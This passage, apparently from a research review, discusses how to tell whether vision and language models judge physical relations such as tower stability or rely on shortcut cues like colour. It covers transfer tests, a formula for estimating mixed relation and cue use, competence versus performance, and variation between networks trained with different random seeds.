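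A cue can also survive in a weaker form. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses a classifier with just two inputs, one for the relation and one for the cue. In one example, the relation input indicates the right answer for 77.5% of the training items and the cue for 90%. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then follows the cue whenever the two disagree. What happens next depends on the test:

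| Test data | Cue right | Score of the trained model | Score if it followed the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue mostly reversed | 35% | 35% | 77.5% |
| Cue slightly weaker | 85% | 85% | 77.5% |

The same model fails one test badly and passes the other, where it scores higher than it would if it used the relation. Similarly, a network that judges towers but measures block positions imprecisely may do better in training by relying on a colour that usually predicts the right answer. A test in which the colour still usually predicts the answer won't reveal that the network relies on it.

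Li also shows that a model can use a cue without failing any test. If the relation input is always right in training and the equally strong cue is only usually right, the model gives the cue some weight, but less than the relation. It therefore makes no errors, even when the cue is reversed. These results are exact for a model with two binary inputs, but they don't show how often large networks behave this way.

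Passing a transfer test is weaker evidence that a network uses a particular rule if other rules would also pass. A test on repainted towers can't distinguish the overlap rule from the centre-of-mass rule. On 20 towers where the two rules disagree, a network that used the overlap rule would get every answer wrong, and a network that guessed would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

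A model may also pass because the testers did part of the task for it. PLATO's testers, for example, gave it a mask for each object, so it did not have to separate the objects itself. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, find that benchmarks can detect separate abilities, such as dividing a scene into objects, but cannot show whether a model can combine them.

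### Scoring a mixture of relation and cue

The argument from a failed test treats a model as having learned either the relation or a shortcut. Many models probably use both, and aligned and conflict items can give a rough estimate of how much they use each. Suppose that a share $r$ of a model's decisions follows the relation, a share $q$ follows the cue and the remaining share $g$ consists of guesses, half of them right. Since the cue is right only on aligned items, the accuracy on aligned items, $A$, and on conflict items, $C$, is

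$$A = r + q + \frac{g}{2}, \qquad C = r + \frac{g}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $q = A - C$. Adding them gives $r = A + C - 1$, because the three shares add up to 1.

| Model | $A$ | $C$ | Relation $r$ | Cue $q$ | Guesses $g$ | Expected when the cue is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.725 |
| Mostly cue | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
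| Mostly relation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the mixture scores 0.50 on conflict items, the relation and the cue determine equal shares of its decisions. Guessing would also give a score of 0.50.

The last column gives the expected score on items whose colour is unrelated to the outcome. Decisions that follow the cue are then right half the time, so the score is $r + q/2 + g/2$, which equals the average of $A$ and $C$. For the mixture, this score is 0.725.

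Now suppose that the mixture scores 0.50 when researchers paint the towers in unfamiliar colours unrelated to stability. Losing the colour cue explains only the drop from 0.95 to 0.725, so this score doesn't show that the model relied entirely on colour. The unfamiliar colours must explain the rest of the drop, perhaps because the model no longer recognises the blocks. Researchers could confirm this by testing the model on familiar colours assigned at random, where it should still score about 0.725.

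The calculation assumes, among other things, that each decision follows either the relation or the cue. The logistic regression that learned from red and blue towers breaks this assumption because it adds the two. For the version in which colour always gave the right answer, the formula gives $r = 0$ and predicts an accuracy of 0.50 on grey towers, but that model judged all of them correctly.

The formula also assumes that the shares are the same for aligned and conflict items, but a model may guess more often on conflict items if they look strange. And $r$ includes every decision that follows something other than the tested cue, so a network that used the overlap rule and ignored colour would have a high $r$ in a colour test without working out a joint centre of mass.

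Small tests also give imprecise estimates of shares. With 100 aligned and 100 conflict items, the estimate of 0.45 for the mixture has a margin of error of about 0.11.

Another limitation is that shares calculated from group scores may not describe any one animal. If the median scores of Albiach-Serrano and colleagues' apes are treated as accuracies, $r$ was 0.64 and $q$, the share of choices that followed the nearest end, was 0.30 when the apes pulled paper strips. With painted strips, the values were 0.14 and 0.80. But only some of the apes ever solved the paper version, so these shares may combine apes that chose in different ways.

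### Competence and performance

A system can fail a test even when it has the knowledge being tested. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies, for example, look longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about falling, but they are too clumsy to show it when they handle their toys.

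Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in ability. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn to speak, possibly because its vocal tract is unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs but no grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people labelled patterns of visual noise that a network had confidently classified as things such as a crossword puzzle. When they could choose only from the network's own set of labels, they picked the same label as the network more often than chance would predict. The same approach would suit several physics tests. People could play the recoloured trap-tube grid, or judge IntPhys 2 from clips as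 short as those V-JEPA can process.

Firestone's treatment of texture and shape is less convincing. The networks that label the cat with elephant skin as an elephant classify by shape instead after further training on pictures in which texture no longer indicates the category. Firestone infers that the networks could have used shape all along and that their original training had not required it. However, the extra training changed the networks, so the result shows only that they can learn to use shape.

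Firestone accepts one failure as a real difference in competence. Nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other. Touching and enclosure are the surface cues for support and containment, so networks of this type may learn them readily even where they struggle with other relations between objects. Such failures don't show what kind of network a task requires. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, argue from a case study of visual reasoning that feedback connections may be unnecessary where earlier work had suggested they were needed.

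*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines linguistic competence more strictly, as the ability to use one's knowledge of a language. Only the relevant properties of words affect a competent speaker's answers. Similarly, a competent model's answers about towers depend on balance and stay the same when the colours change, so a transfer test measures competence directly. The information about stability that a linear probe found in Qwen3-VL-8B would count as understanding only if the model used it to answer.

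This definition is better for asking whether a model judges towers by balance, while Firestone's is better for asking whether it could do so with little further training. The two conflict when a model has a mechanism for balance but colour overrides it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that errors caused by one circuit in a network interfering with another may deserve to be excused, as a speaker's slips of the tongue are. For towers, researchers could check whether removing the interference restores the right answers. A model that is right about grey towers and wrong about blue ones can judge balance but doesn't do so reliably, whereas one that is wrong about both shows no sign of that ability.

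Researchers can also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine against an inflated view of human competence. Adults sometimes avoid the harmless inverted trap, and Zhang and colleagues' participants misjudged most of the stable four-block towers. If a network made either mistake, researchers would probably say it had learned a shortcut.

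### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

A test result describes one trained network, and another network trained the same way might have done better or worse. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. In their epidemic example, early case counts show how fast infections are growing, but many combinations of infectiousness and length of illness produce the same growth. Forecasts based on these combinations fit the early data equally well but disagree about the peak by orders of magnitude.

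The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, differing only in the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

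Copies can also differ in how much they rely on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. For each version, they measured how closely its tendency to link occupations with women or men followed real employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

They distinguish this from a conflict built into the data, where a model has to use the misleading cue to get the best possible training score. Li's example contains such a conflict because the cue is right more often than the relation. In a set of towers where all the stable ones are red, both rules are always right, so the data don't determine which one a network learns. Training several copies can help tell these situations apart. If the copies vary widely on conflict items, the data probably don't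 determine which rule is learned. If they all follow the cue, either the data or the training procedure favours it.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report one score for each combination of training task and method, so their table can't show how much another seed would have changed the results. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, uses simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

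Averaging over copies of a network can also mislead. Among the parenthesis networks with two or three layers, some learned to count and others to check the nesting, depending partly on the seed. A half-and-half mixture would average about 50% on the conflict items, which describes neither kind of network. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow without using conflict items. If some of its attention heads, the parts that select which symbols to use, tracked where nesting broke down in ordinary strings, the network usually followed the nesting rule on the conflict items. Yet when the team tested the effect of these heads, some worked against that rule. An internal signal of the relation can therefore help predict a model's behaviour without producing it, which is another reason for caution about probes.

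### The cases side by side

The table compares some of the main tests in these terms. Where a score fell, the result column gives the scores before and after the change.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, shorter towers | One block fewer | Balance rule, type of block | About 90% to about 50% | Rule tied to the typical shifts in four-block towers |
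| Wenke and colleagues, trap tube | Colours of nearly everything | What each object does | No scenes solved | Colour shortcut; trap and exit impossible to tell apart; too little training |
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, photographs | Material, lighting, viewpoint | Question, number of blocks | About 95% to about 60% | Pixel shortcut; failure to find the blocks; unfamiliar arrangements |
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2025), towers and pyramids | Arrangement, question | Coloured blocks, need for support | Poor transfer both ways | Red block's place in its row; sound rule limited to one arrangement |
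| Pramod and colleagues (2022), stability | Type of scene | Stable or unstable | 60–75% to near chance | Cue specific to one type of scene; too few photographs |
| Kang and colleagues, balls and squares | Pairing of colour and shape | Each colour and shape, steady motion | Wrong shape in all 1,400 clips | Colour cue, favoured for its area or its simplicity |
| Shamsian and colleagues, transformer | Cone moves | Cone covers the snitch | Overlap score 70.7 to 28.3 | Rule that hidden things stay put; trouble linking the snitch to its cover |
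| Aulet and colleagues, scrambled towers | Order of the pieces | Most edges and colours | Still above chance | Edge cue, alone or alongside the relation |
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2023), support videos | Possible or impossible outcome | Opening frame | Mostly right on three of four rules | Knowledge of support; expecting every upper block to fall |

The tests by Kang and Shamsian leave the fewest explanations open, because both used familiar objects and put a specific simple rule in conflict with the right answer. The photographs changed several things at once, so they leave many more explanations open.

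Two more sets of pictures would narrow down the explanations for Qwen3-VL-8B's result on the photographs. Researchers could build real towers in which only the top cube is off-centre, as in the simulated training pictures, and photograph them from the same angle. They could also use the simulator to draw exact copies of the towers already photographed. If the model failed only on the real versions of the simple towers, the cause would be how photographs look. If it failed only on the simulated copies of the real towers, the cause would be the arrangement of the blocks, and the leading explanation would be that the model checks only the top cube.
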